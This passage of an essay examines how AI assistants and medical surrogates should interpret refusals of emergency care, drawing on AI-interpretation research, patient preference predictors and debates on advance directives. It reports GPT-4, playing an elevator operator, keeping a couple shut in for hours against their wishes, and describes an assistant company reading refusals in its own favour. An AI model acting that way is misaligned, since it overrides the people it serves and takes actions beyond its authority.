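The discussion so far treats Ana's meaning as a fact in her head that the assistant tries to infer. Her meaning can also be understood another way, and the difference matters when the inference is wrong. Suppose Ana meant to refuse every ambulance, for reasons she told nobody, and the assistant reasonably concludes from the false alarms that she did not. Did her refusal cover the call?

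If the scope of a refusal depends on what the person privately intended, her refusal covered this case, and the assistant went against her will, though it could not have known. But if the scope depends on the evidence she gave others, the refusal did not apply, because nothing she said or did would have shown a reasonable listener that she meant it for a case like this.

The private view is attractive because it is Ana's life and her decision, and her control over it should not depend on how well she expresses herself. But other people have to act on a refusal, and they cannot act on an intention they have no way of discovering. Ana may also have had no relevant intention. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava paper, describes the true goal as something the designer knows implicitly. Ana may have known implicitly that she wanted help in a real emergency. She may equally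 have had no view about lying unconscious on the floor when she spoke, so no private intention could decide the matter.

The law uses both ideas. In agency law, an agent's authority depends on a reasonable belief drawn from the principal's words and conduct. Tort law distinguishes actual consent from apparent consent. In Simons's example, nobody is liable for vaccinating the ship's passenger who held out her arm, but this does not mean in law that she was willing.

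Before the call, an assistant should act the same way on either view, because it can only go by its evidence. The views differ afterwards on whether Ana has a complaint against an assistant that did everything right. On the private view she does, and the assistant's makers owe her at least an apology and a change to its settings, whereas on the evidence view she has no complaint and was only unlucky.

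The evidence view also raises the question of whose evidence counts. Ana knew that the assistant had made the two mistaken calls and could fairly assume that it had kept a record of them. If the manufacturer designed it to keep her sentence but delete the call history, then she supplied complete evidence and the manufacturer discarded part of it. It would be unfair to hold her to the bare words just because the device had no other evidence. A system that will interpret a standing instruction should therefore store what prompted the instruction along with its words.

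### Whether different readers agree

Even with a full record, two systems could reach different conclusions about what someone meant. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models that follow written principles. It opens with a 2024 dialogue in which GPT-4, now an old model, plays an elevator operator that must obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An earlier passenger has mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. A couple who seem not to know about it step in and insist on going to the lobby.

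GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the elevator where it was, reasoning that imprisoning the couple would harm them less than letting them out. The paper reports that the model eventually released them, but the transcript in its appendix ends with the doors still shut. GPT-4 kept them shut after eight hours of shouting. After sixteen hours, with one passenger in tears, it suggested only that someone alert the building's management.

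The case shows how much can depend on one word, since the result follows from reading "harm" broadly in the first law's clause on inaction. It is weaker evidence against reading for what a speaker meant, because the model was applying a general rule, on hearsay, against two people who were in front of it and telling it what they wanted. The situation was also not an emergency as defined here, because the model could have asked them whether they knew about the virus.

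He and colleagues then measured disagreement on a larger scale. They took 56 principles that Anthropic published in 2023 for training its model Claude and reworded them as rules, such as "your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

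The researchers chose the five rules with the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. Five models judged each reply once without guidance and once under each of twelve interpretive strategies adapted from legal practice. The Narrow strategy instructs the model to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, while Broad instructs it to consider what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted the rule to achieve. The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

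| Rule (shortened) | No guidance | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

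Guidance usually increased agreement, but much disagreement remained. Keeping to the words produced more agreement than reading for purpose on two rules and less on the other three, though the difference was small for the equality rule. This complicates the argument from Hannikainen's coordination game that people can converge by sticking to the text, although the result covers only these models and these vague rules. Where the Narrow and Broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, the models' unguided answers leaned towards Broad on average. This may differ from the rigid refusals that DiSorbo and colleagues found because those models were deciding whether to make an exception, while these were judging someone else's compliance.

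Rewriting the rules had a much larger effect, although He and colleagues measured it differently. They had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply all twelve strategies to a different set of five rules, and a smaller model revised the wording to make the twelve verdicts agree. On the 5,000 conversations, average entropy was 0.27 to 0.41 before revision and 0.02 to 0.10 with the best revisions.

Agreement of this kind does not guarantee that the rule still means what its author wanted. One revision replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a duty not to "promote or condone" it, which is easier to check and requires less. Most of the seven people who reviewed it thought it kept the original meaning. They were less happy with a method that relied only on prompting the smaller model and turned "minimise long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for an original song or rhyme that promotes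 good behaviour. He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not ensure that a revised rule matches the rule-maker's intent. Someone could likewise revise Ana's sentence to "never call an ambulance, even if I am unconscious", which every reader would interpret the same way but which would probably misstate what she wanted.

Their comparison with legislation is more useful for Ana's case. Courts can use the record of a legislature's debates and drafts to interpret a statute, but He and colleagues note that AI principles generally come without such a record. The two false alarms provide similar background for Ana's instruction, as Ben's talk with his doctor does in his case.

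### Readings that suit the reader

A more serious worry than honest disagreement is that the assistant, or the company behind it, could use "what she meant" to justify what it already wanted to do. A customer dying beside a silent assistant is likely to hurt the business more than a customer being annoyed by an ambulance, so the company has a reason to conclude that people who refuse ambulances never quite mean it. An assistant acting on that conclusion would probably be right about Ana, but it would also send a crew to Ben.

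Agency law has long dealt with agents who interpret instructions in their own interest. According to DeMott, whom Kolt quotes, the agent's duty of loyalty sets the standard for interpreting instructions, and an agent may not exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. If this rule applied to a company that trained its assistant to doubt every refusal in order to protect the company from lawsuits, the company would be breaking it. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to make them part of alignment.

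Requiring a reading to rest on what the principal said or did is a further check. To call for Ana, the assistant must be able to cite the two false alarms, and it would have no such evidence for calling for Ben. An auditor can check this against the stored records, although that takes more judgment than matching a log against a sentence. Software has one advantage over a human agent here because, as Desai and Riedl note, its designers can require it to report to the principal and leave it little room to disobey. The assistant could record its reading and the evidence for it before acting, so that it cannot make up a better reason later.

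Even with these checks, the company that builds the assistant still decides which events it stores and what it assumes about people in general. A biased assumption could affect many decisions without being visible in any single log. Auditors would have to examine how the assistant treats many customers, especially how often it sets aside refusals compared with permissions. If it nearly always concludes that people meant whatever is safest for the company, it is probably not reading their instructions for what they meant.

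## The view that the system should do what the person would choose now

If Ben was thinking only of his illness when he refused ambulances, he had no view about choking on bread, and studying his words more closely will not produce one. The assistant can still predict his choice by considering what he would say if it could bring him round for a moment, explain that bread is blocking his airway and offer to call an ambulance. He would probably accept.

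Later events also count, as with Ana's unspoken regret. Suppose Ben did mean to refuse every ambulance, but six months later his daughter became pregnant and he began telling friends that he wanted to live to see the baby. On this view, his instruction is evidence of what he would choose now, and what he told his friends can outweigh it.

### Substituted judgment and hypothetical consent

Doctors and families already make predictions of this kind. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, a severe brain injury has left her in a persistent vegetative state, and she depends on artificial feeding. She had not recorded any treatment wishes, and her husband and parents cannot agree on what she would choose. Under substituted judgment,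 they must set aside what they would want for themselves and follow her likely choice.

Supporters of this standard argue that it preserves a person's autonomy when they cannot exercise it. Often no single treatment is medically best, and the choice depends on how much the patient values a longer life compared with a more comfortable one. A relative or doctor who decides by their own values takes over a decision that belongs to the patient.

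One objection, associated with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that hypothetical consent is not consent. Predicting that Ana would agree to an ambulance does not give others permission to send one, because she gives permission by agreeing, and she has not done so. Similarly, election officials who could predict a voter's ballot with 99 percent accuracy would still have no right to fill it in for her.

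Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, apply a similar thought to medicine. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that a person who writes one is making a decision as well as giving evidence of their preferences. Funer and Hempeler therefore defend a widely accepted ranking. Stand-ins should follow the patient's expressed wishes if there are any, otherwise the wishes they can infer from the patient's values and past choices, and if they can't infer any, they should do what is best for the patient. On this ranking, Ben's refusal is decisive in the situations it covers, and prediction matters only in others, such as choking. Someone who holds the predicted-choice view without the ranking would let a confident enough prediction override Ben's refusal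 even in the situation he had planned for.

The objection shows that a prediction cannot do everything consent does, but predictions may still matter. While Ana is unconscious, she is making no choice that a prediction could replace. Treatment that fits her own commitments respects her more than treatment that fits someone else's. David Enoch's distinction between refusals based on deep commitments and refusals based on fear supports this reply. It suggests that a choice is worth respecting partly because it reflects what the person cares about.

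However, the reply changes what the system has to predict. If commitments are what matter, the system should predict the choice that fits Ana's values, which may differ from the answer she would give. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept this in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They would not withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped her from agreeing while awake. Simons would hold a doctor to a signed refusal even if the same fear caused it. The two positions are compatible if a signed refusal is a decision and a predicted one is not. But someone has to judge which of Ana's likely answers express her values and which only her fears, and a system allowed to discount fears could dismiss almost any refusal as fear.

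### How well relatives predict

Researchers cannot ask unconscious patients what they want, so they use imagined cases to test surrogates (the relatives or others who would decide for a patient). *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) is a systematic review of these tests. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the review's method and results. In each of 16 studies, patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in situations where they could not decide for themselves, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. One scenario described a patient in a coma after a major stroke, unlikely to wake, and asked whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped.

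Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted about 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them than when the law had assigned them, or when they had discussed the patient's wishes. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

Some surrogates may not have been trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers explicitly told relatives to use substituted judgment.

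Most of this research concerns long illnesses. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) came closer to an emergency in a study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. They interviewed 200 pairs in a Michigan emergency department about what the patient would want after a sudden stroke. The first question offered a standard clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. The others each offered that drug or a less familiar option: a procedure to remove the clot, a trial that assigned treatments at random in equal numbers, or a trial that shifted patients towards whichever treatment was working better. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of patients who gave the majority answer.

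| Choice | Patients who said yes | Surrogates who matched their patient | Patients who gave the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug, or no treatment | 195 of 200 | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal instead of the drug | 19 of 200 | 87% | 90.5% |
| Ordinary trial | 43 of 200 | 74% | 78.5% |
| Trial that adjusts as it goes | 116 of 200 | 49% | 58% |

Surrogates predicted patients' choices about the standard drug very well because nearly everyone wanted it. Only five patients would have refused it, and their surrogates predicted just one of those refusals. An assistant that predicted no better than these relatives would nearly always be right about people like Ana and usually wrong about people like Ben. In every scenario, assuming the patient wanted what most patients wanted would have been more accurate than asking the surrogate, although nobody could have been sure of the majority's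 choice beforehand.

The direction of surrogates' errors seems to depend on the choice. Earlier research on patients with cognitive impairment found that when surrogates erred more in one direction, it was towards too much treatment. In the stroke study, surrogates leaned towards the standard option. They turned down clot removal or the ordinary trial for patients who wanted it about twice as often as they accepted it for patients who didn't. For the standard drug, they made four errors in each direction.

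In *Substituted Judgment* (2008), Torke, Alexander and Lantos argue that evidence of this kind shows that the moral basis of substituted judgment is unsound. Defenders can reply that poor predictions are a reason to find better ones, as researchers working on preference predictors are trying to do.

### Predicting from what other people want

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could replace the surrogate's knowledge of the patient. From surveys of the American public, they concluded that most people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and most refuse it if the chance is lower. They applied this rule to every patient in the scenarios that gave enough information to use it. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than the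 review's 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

The rule contained no information about the individual, but Shalowitz and colleagues expected a better version to include some. Their example is a highly educated Native American man of 70 with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If a database showed that 90 percent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, his doctor would have strong evidence that he would too. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor, an algorithm that would use a large survey to link people's treatment choices to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Its prediction could inform a discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also serve as a default that a surrogate can reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could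 override.

Many people seem willing to accept a tool that predicts what a patient would choose. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing the ability to decide after a car accident. About 79 percent wanted doctors to use such a tool, and 15 percent did not.

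Critics say that the Patient Preference Predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. If it refuses antibiotics for the man with pneumonia because other educated men of his age would refuse them, his own reasons play no part in the decision, even if the answer is right. Relying on such evidence can also lead to wrong predictions. The simple rule from 2007 would predict that Ben wants life-saving treatment as long as he has a small chance of thinking and talking afterwards. He might well have that chance, but he refused anyway. The rule was intended only for patients whose wishes are unknown, so its makers would not have applied it to Ben.

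### Predicting from the person's own records

Earp and colleagues (2024) propose a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. They would further train a large language model on text by or about one person. The text might include emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. People could also play simple games in which they repeatedly choose between outcomes, which might reveal values they could not describe. Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on them more times.

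The P4 would predict which treatment the person would want and how strong and certain that preference is. It would also predict how the person would want others to reach the decision, such as how much say the family should have. Based on S's own writing, it might predict a good chance that she would want artificial feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

Evidence that the P4 would work is still limited. Earp and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest thing to one is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, a study by two of their critics, Starke and Jox, and others. The study built three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, one used data likely to be in medical records,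 and one added richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted better than the person's partner, but even the most accurate, at 70.6 percent on average, was wrong about three people in ten. Surrogates in the 2006 review were almost as accurate, at 68 percent.

Earp and colleagues see more promise in a study in which researchers from Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people from long interviews about their lives. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a social survey about 85 percent as well as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68 percent, not 85 percent. The survey asked about social attitudes, so the result may not carry over to decisions about dying.

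No test can fully settle how accurate such a system is, because patients who die cannot confirm its prediction and the illness may have changed those who recover. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the answers people give to imagined cases and, where possible, with what patients say shortly before they lose the ability to decide. This is a fair way to compare the system with a relative, but a poor way to test whether its predictions reflect a person's deeper values, because they can only be checked against the answers people actually give, including those that come from fear.

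### A prototype that learns from its user

For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built ACPAgent, a prototype that makes resuscitation decisions for its user. They tried it in four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, six of whom could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

Participants first chose the activities and goals that mattered to them, such as independence or avoiding suffering, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. Then they went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagreed about CPR. In each one, they said whether they would want CPR and why, and only then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons. They could correct it before the next scenario. The prototype adapted to each participant only by adding their latest answers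 to its next prompt for the underlying model, GPT-4o.

Participants said they agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7 percent). But in nine of those 65, it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its recommendation after reading its reasons. It therefore matched their original choices in only 56 of the 75 (about 75 percent). The choices Sim and colleagues list show that giving everyone the most popular answer in each scenario would have matched 53, although those answers could be known only after participants had chosen. Nine participants also changed at least one of their preference settings between scenarios.

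Sim and colleagues suggest that ACPAgent shaped its users' views while they shaped its advice. One participant said that it gave her words for what she was feeling. We cannot tell from the agreement rate whether it helped her see what she already wanted or persuaded her with a fluent argument. Another participant complained that it was too agreeable and never challenged him. The scenarios were imaginary, and each person took part in only one session, so the study cannot show whether ACPAgent would predict what they would want in a real illness.

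The discussions afterwards show why individual reasons matter. One widow chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew that it often fails, because she wanted her children to feel that someone had tried and not to feel guilty. An assistant with only her low expectations of CPR to go on could easily have predicted that she would refuse it. Another participant recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A stored record of her wish might have prevented this without any need for prediction.

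### Appointing a chatbot as the decision-maker

Some participants wanted ACPAgent to have legal authority to defend their wishes against relatives or doctors, while others insisted that a person must make the final decision. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, a 2026 essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, considers what would happen if patients appointed "roboagents", chatbots that would make medical decisions for them once they could no longer decide. A roboagent could be a companion that knows the patient well, or a chatbot that nobody had trained on the patient's values. The essay explores the consequences for autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for clear law and ethical guidance on the status of these systems.

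Appointing a decision-maker in advance partly answers the objection that hypothetical consent is not consent. If Ana appoints a chatbot to decide for her, its authority comes from something she actually did while she could still decide. Patients can already appoint a relative who predicts their wishes badly, and they may have reasons other than accuracy for doing so. Shalowitz and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2007, that people could state in an advance directive whether they wanted a surrogate or a statistical prediction to guide their treatment.

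Even so, the appointment needs to be informed. Someone who appoints a sister has usually seen her make decisions for years, but few people could know how a chatbot would decide in an emergency, and its maker might change the model after they had appointed it. A chatbot that knows nothing about the patient's values also cannot usefully exercise substituted judgment. It would have to fall back on what most people want, although the patient might believe it was speaking for them personally. Ana asked for an assistant that can call an ambulance, which is far from appointing it to make medical decisions. Her assistant can't claim that authority just because it has years of her conversations.

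### Either unnecessary or unhelpful

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani presents a dilemma for personalised predictors. If a patient's records contain relevant evidence, such as a message about life support, relatives and doctors could read it themselves, so a model trained on it is unnecessary. The model is also worse than the message, because training loses context, such as when the patient wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, but it will have to draw on patterns from its general training data. In Marchegiani's example, it might predict that a patient would refuse life support because she orders Chinese food and watches horror films. That would be a population-based prediction presented as the patient's own view, and families would find it hard to tell the difference.

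Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources. It would sort them by whether they support or oppose a treatment. Relatives and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar worry, that a personalised model might fall back on the views most common in its general training data. They regard this as a technical problem, since developers can control how strongly the personal data affects the model. They also expect a P4 to give reasons that people can check. For example, it might report that John once emailed Jack about Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. But this example supports Marchegiani's case, because relatives can read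 the email themselves if it exists, and a language model may invent it if it does not.

A better reply concerns evidence that falls between the two cases. A person may never have mentioned life support but may have shown in hundreds of small ways what she thinks about dependence, pain and her family. No single piece of this evidence settles the question, and a relative could not read it all. A model might combine it into a reasonable prediction, much as an old friend does. Marchegiani would probably answer that only direct statements of the patient's values should count. That seems too strict, because people often learn what a friend values by watching what they do. Still, the prototype that used personal information reached only about 70 percent, so the claim that a model can combine such clues well is still unproven.

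Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI-based predictors and found more arguments against the predictors than for them. Medical data may carry biases that the predictor repeats or amplifies. People may also care who decides for them, and a correct prediction does not satisfy a patient who wanted her husband to decide. Some critics worry about private data, and others fear that doctors will gain power at the expense of families. Earp and colleagues answer that a model can run locally, that people can choose which records it uses, and that families could decline to use it unless the patient is known to have wanted it. They also plan for the P4 to predict how patients want others to decide.

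The philosopher Nate Sharadin raises a stronger objection, that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness, can change a language model's answer. If Ana's predicted choice changes when "should I call" is reworded as "is it necessary to call", the prediction reflects the wording more than it reflects Ana. Earp and colleagues agree that this needs systematic testing and note that wording also affects people's answers. Developers can at least word the same question in many ways beforehand and distrust the predictions that change.

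### When there are only seconds to act

Most replies to these objections assume that someone has time to think. Earp and colleagues want doctors and relatives to weigh a prediction together with other evidence, and Marchegiani relies on them to interpret what the retriever finds. Nobody can do either while Ana is on the floor. If the assistant retrieves three of her old messages about hospitals, it has to decide for itself how much each one matters, and in doing so it predicts Ana's choice. Marchegiani's case for retrieval is therefore weaker in an emergency, although her warning about lost context still applies.

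Earp and colleagues claim that the advantages of a P4 include speed and more recent information than an old directive may contain. But a fast answer is useful only if the assistant can describe the situation accurately. Whether Ana would want help may depend on whether she has fainted or had a severe stroke, and the assistant probably cannot tell. Participants in the ACPAgent workshops faced a milder version of this problem. One wanted to know what kind of stroke a scenario involved, and another said she could not decide without knowing how much she would suffer. Without such details, the assistant can only predict whether Ana would want someone to come and find out what is wrong.

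Hospitals rely on a default in emergencies. In Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, the intensive care physician Emily Moin explains that when her team does not know a patient's wishes, it leans towards giving CPR until it reaches a surrogate or judges that further effort is no longer appropriate. This gains time when the patient's wishes are unknown, but if applied to someone who has refused CPR, it imposes the treatment they wanted to avoid.

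A predictor can improve on treating everyone only by identifying the people who would refuse, which is difficult when there are few of them. In the stroke study, 2.5 percent of patients would have refused the standard drug. Suppose a predictor correctly identifies 80 percent of refusers and wrongly identifies 5 percent of everyone else as refusers. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 20 of the 25 refusers and 49 people who wanted the drug, so most of the 69 people left untreated because of its predictions would have wanted treatment.

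An earlier instruction changes these numbers. Of 1,000 people who have told an assistant never to call an ambulance, perhaps half meant it to cover a real emergency. The same predictor would then identify 400 of the 500 refusers and wrongly mark only 25 of the other 500. Prediction is therefore more useful for working out which people meant a refusal than for finding refusers among people who have said nothing. A system that relied on it would still send an unwanted ambulance to 100 people and leave 25 without the help they wanted.

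The assistant can also make its prediction before the emergency. Earp and colleagues report that two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested that a P4 could draft advance directives for people to correct and approve while they are still able to. Similarly, during the eight months after Ana's complaint, her assistant could tell her that it expects she would want an ambulance if she were unconscious, and ask whether that is right. If she says yes, it will have her actual consent to act on when it finds her on the floor.

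## The view that the person's present interests come first

If the assistant never asked Ana that question, then when it finds her on the floor it has only one sentence she said eight months ago, when she was well and knew nothing about this collapse. On the interests reading, what is best for her now comes first.

Defenders of this view point out that anyone giving instructions in advance has to imagine the emergency, while whoever is present can see at least some of what has happened. The consequences also fall on the person as she is now. Ana lost nothing by giving the instruction, but she may die if the assistant follows it while she is unconscious on the floor. Under this view, the assistant also doesn't have to guess what Ana would say. It can rely on the general fact that someone who cannot be woken is usually better off if help comes.

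### Treatment without consent

Hospitals appear to treat unconscious strangers under a rule like the tort test for rescuers. According to Pope (2025), in *Consent and Surrogate Decision Making*, American doctors may treat without consent when the decision cannot wait and neither the patient nor anyone authorized to decide for the patient can consent. If the patient has left a clearly applicable advance directive, or a POLST (a form that records a seriously ill patient's treatment wishes as medical orders), doctors can follow it.

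However, Pope calls this exception presumed consent. As in Mrs Malette's case, it rests on the assumption that the patient would agree, so a clear refusal removes it. If it rested on the patient's interests, a known refusal would be one more thing to weigh.

Ana's false alarms leave room to doubt that her refusal clearly applies, while Ben's refusal comes much closer to a directive that clearly applies. In both cases, an assistant has less excuse than an emergency doctor for overriding the refusal. A doctor who never finds the card in the purse can treat in good faith, but an assistant that stored the sentence has a record of the refusal.

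### A contented patient who had refused treatment

Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed about whether present interests should ever outweigh a clear earlier refusal. Their standard example is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells her story from Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who met Margo, thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while still well, had refused all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask whether her doctors should then withhold antibiotics if she catches a pneumonia that the drugs would easily cure.

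Dworkin's answer distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying music or avoiding boredom. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come about, even if one never feels the benefit. For example, a sailor may want his wooden boat to survive him, and people who look after it once he is dead do so for his sake. Margo's pleasure in her days is experiential, while her earlier wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia is critical. Dworkin holds that this critical interest is still hers and still matters more, although she can no longer understand it.

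Dworkin also has to explain why the earlier Margo has authority over the later one. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why anyone should respect other people's choices. He rejects the common answer that people know their own interests best, because we also let people do things they admit are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia has lost that ability, so he thinks we should respect the decisions she made while she had it, an idea he calls precedent autonomy.

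Dworkin accepts that this can have harsh results. If a patient with dementia begged for treatment that her earlier document refused, respecting her autonomy would mean denying it to her. He allows that doctors might be unable to refuse her, and might have other good reasons to treat her, though this would go against her autonomy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Dresser with the argument that decisions can affect only the present and the future, so serving interests the patient no longer has is pointless. She also argued in 1986 that dementia may change someone's mind so much that, on some theories of personal identity, the patient is a different person from the one who wrote the advance directive. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.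 According to UVA Law's *Dresser: Complete Autonomy Not the Solution for Dementia Patients*, she thinks people who write directives may not picture how they would experience life with dementia. Dresser (2018) adds that society's duties to people living with disabilities are a reason to limit what directives can control.

The argument from identity leads to unacceptable conclusions. If Margo were a new person, she would have no claim to the earlier Margo's savings, and the earlier Margo's children would not be hers. Dworkin admits that many of his conclusions would fail if identity did not survive dementia, but few people who visit a parent with dementia believe they are visiting someone else. The argument about time is also doubtful, since keeping a promise to someone who has died does not seem pointless.

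But Dworkin must show that critical interests not only survive but also outweigh whatever the present patient has to live for. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still value her family even if she is too confused to act on that, and that these values should count. For Seana Shiffrin, it is enough that the patient can make choices and have preferences. Jaworska also argues that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the present patient stands to lose her life. On that comparison, Margo should get the antibiotics. This seems right for someone so contented, but a patient who is frightened and in constant pain may have a present interest in leaving the pneumonia untreated.

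### What carries over to a sudden collapse

Ana and Ben have not changed the way Margo has. An hour before the collapse, each had much the same memories and values as on the day they gave the instruction, so the arguments about identity do not apply. Ana also isn't living a contented life whose simple pleasures compete with her earlier convictions, as Margo is. If Ana had refused every ambulance with full conviction, Dworkin's case for respecting her refusal would apply more strongly to her than to Margo. He remarks that someone who objects to a treatment and then falls unconscious can still be said to object.

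Dresser's doubt about foresight does apply to emergencies. Imagining a cardiac arrest while annoyed about a false alarm is probably no easier than imagining life with dementia, and Ana may not have tried. Dworkin's theory allows for this, because precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision that contemplated the patient's present circumstances. Other people may not construct one from her habits or general outlook. Without such a decision, Dworkin would have them act in her best interests, and he treats what she would probably have preferred as evidence of those interests. So even Dworkin, who defends the earlier self, would probably send Ana an ambulance. Ben's instruction meets Dworkin's condition if he collapses from his illness, but probably not if he is choking on bread.

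A half-conscious person is a harder case. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood but pleads for it when he is about to die. If the man is still competent, the doctors should give him blood, even if they expect him to be appalled the next day. If an accident has deranged him, his plea does not cancel the refusal. Suppose Ben, confused from lack of oxygen, whispers "help me". On Dworkin's view, the assistant must judge whether Ben has changed his mind or is no longer capable of changing it. A doctor would find that difficult, and a home assistant would probably do worse. If the assistant treats every plea for help as withdrawing the refusal, it will sometimes go against a considered decision. That seems less bad than leaving a man to die when he may have meant his plea.

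### The Dutch rulings of April 2020

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands has ruled on a real case in which a patient with dementia had earlier asked for more than the withholding of treatment. In 2016, a doctor carried out euthanasia on a 74-year-old woman (Associated Press, 2020) who had advanced dementia and lived in a nursing home in The Hague (Buijsen, *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*). The woman had written down what she wanted if she developed advanced dementia and had to move into a nursing home. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that the doctor should have done more to establish that the patient wanted to go through with euthanasia (DutchNews, *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient*, 2020).

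A district court acquitted the doctor in September 2019. In separate disciplinary proceedings, a medical tribunal gave her a warning and held that there was no room to interpret the woman's written request. The procurator general then brought both cases before the Supreme Court "in the interest of the law", a procedure that clarifies the law without further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*).

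The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) reports that on 21 April 2020 the court upheld the reasoning behind the acquittal and set aside the tribunal's decision. A request of this kind must specifically ask for the patient's life to be ended when advanced dementia has left them unable to express their will. Doctors should interpret it by its wording and by other circumstances that show what the patient intended. Even when the request covers the situation, the patient's behaviour or remarks may rule out acting on it if they show that the patient's actual condition is not the one the request describes.

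The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. In its summary of the judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) says that advanced dementia can cause such suffering even without another illness. It sees reason to consult two independent doctors rather than one. Because these patients may behave irrationally or unpredictably, a doctor may also have reason to give them medication beforehand. Doctors rarely act on such requests. Medical Xpress (2020) counts fewer than 20 cases of euthanasia in advanced dementia between 2002 and the 2019 trial.

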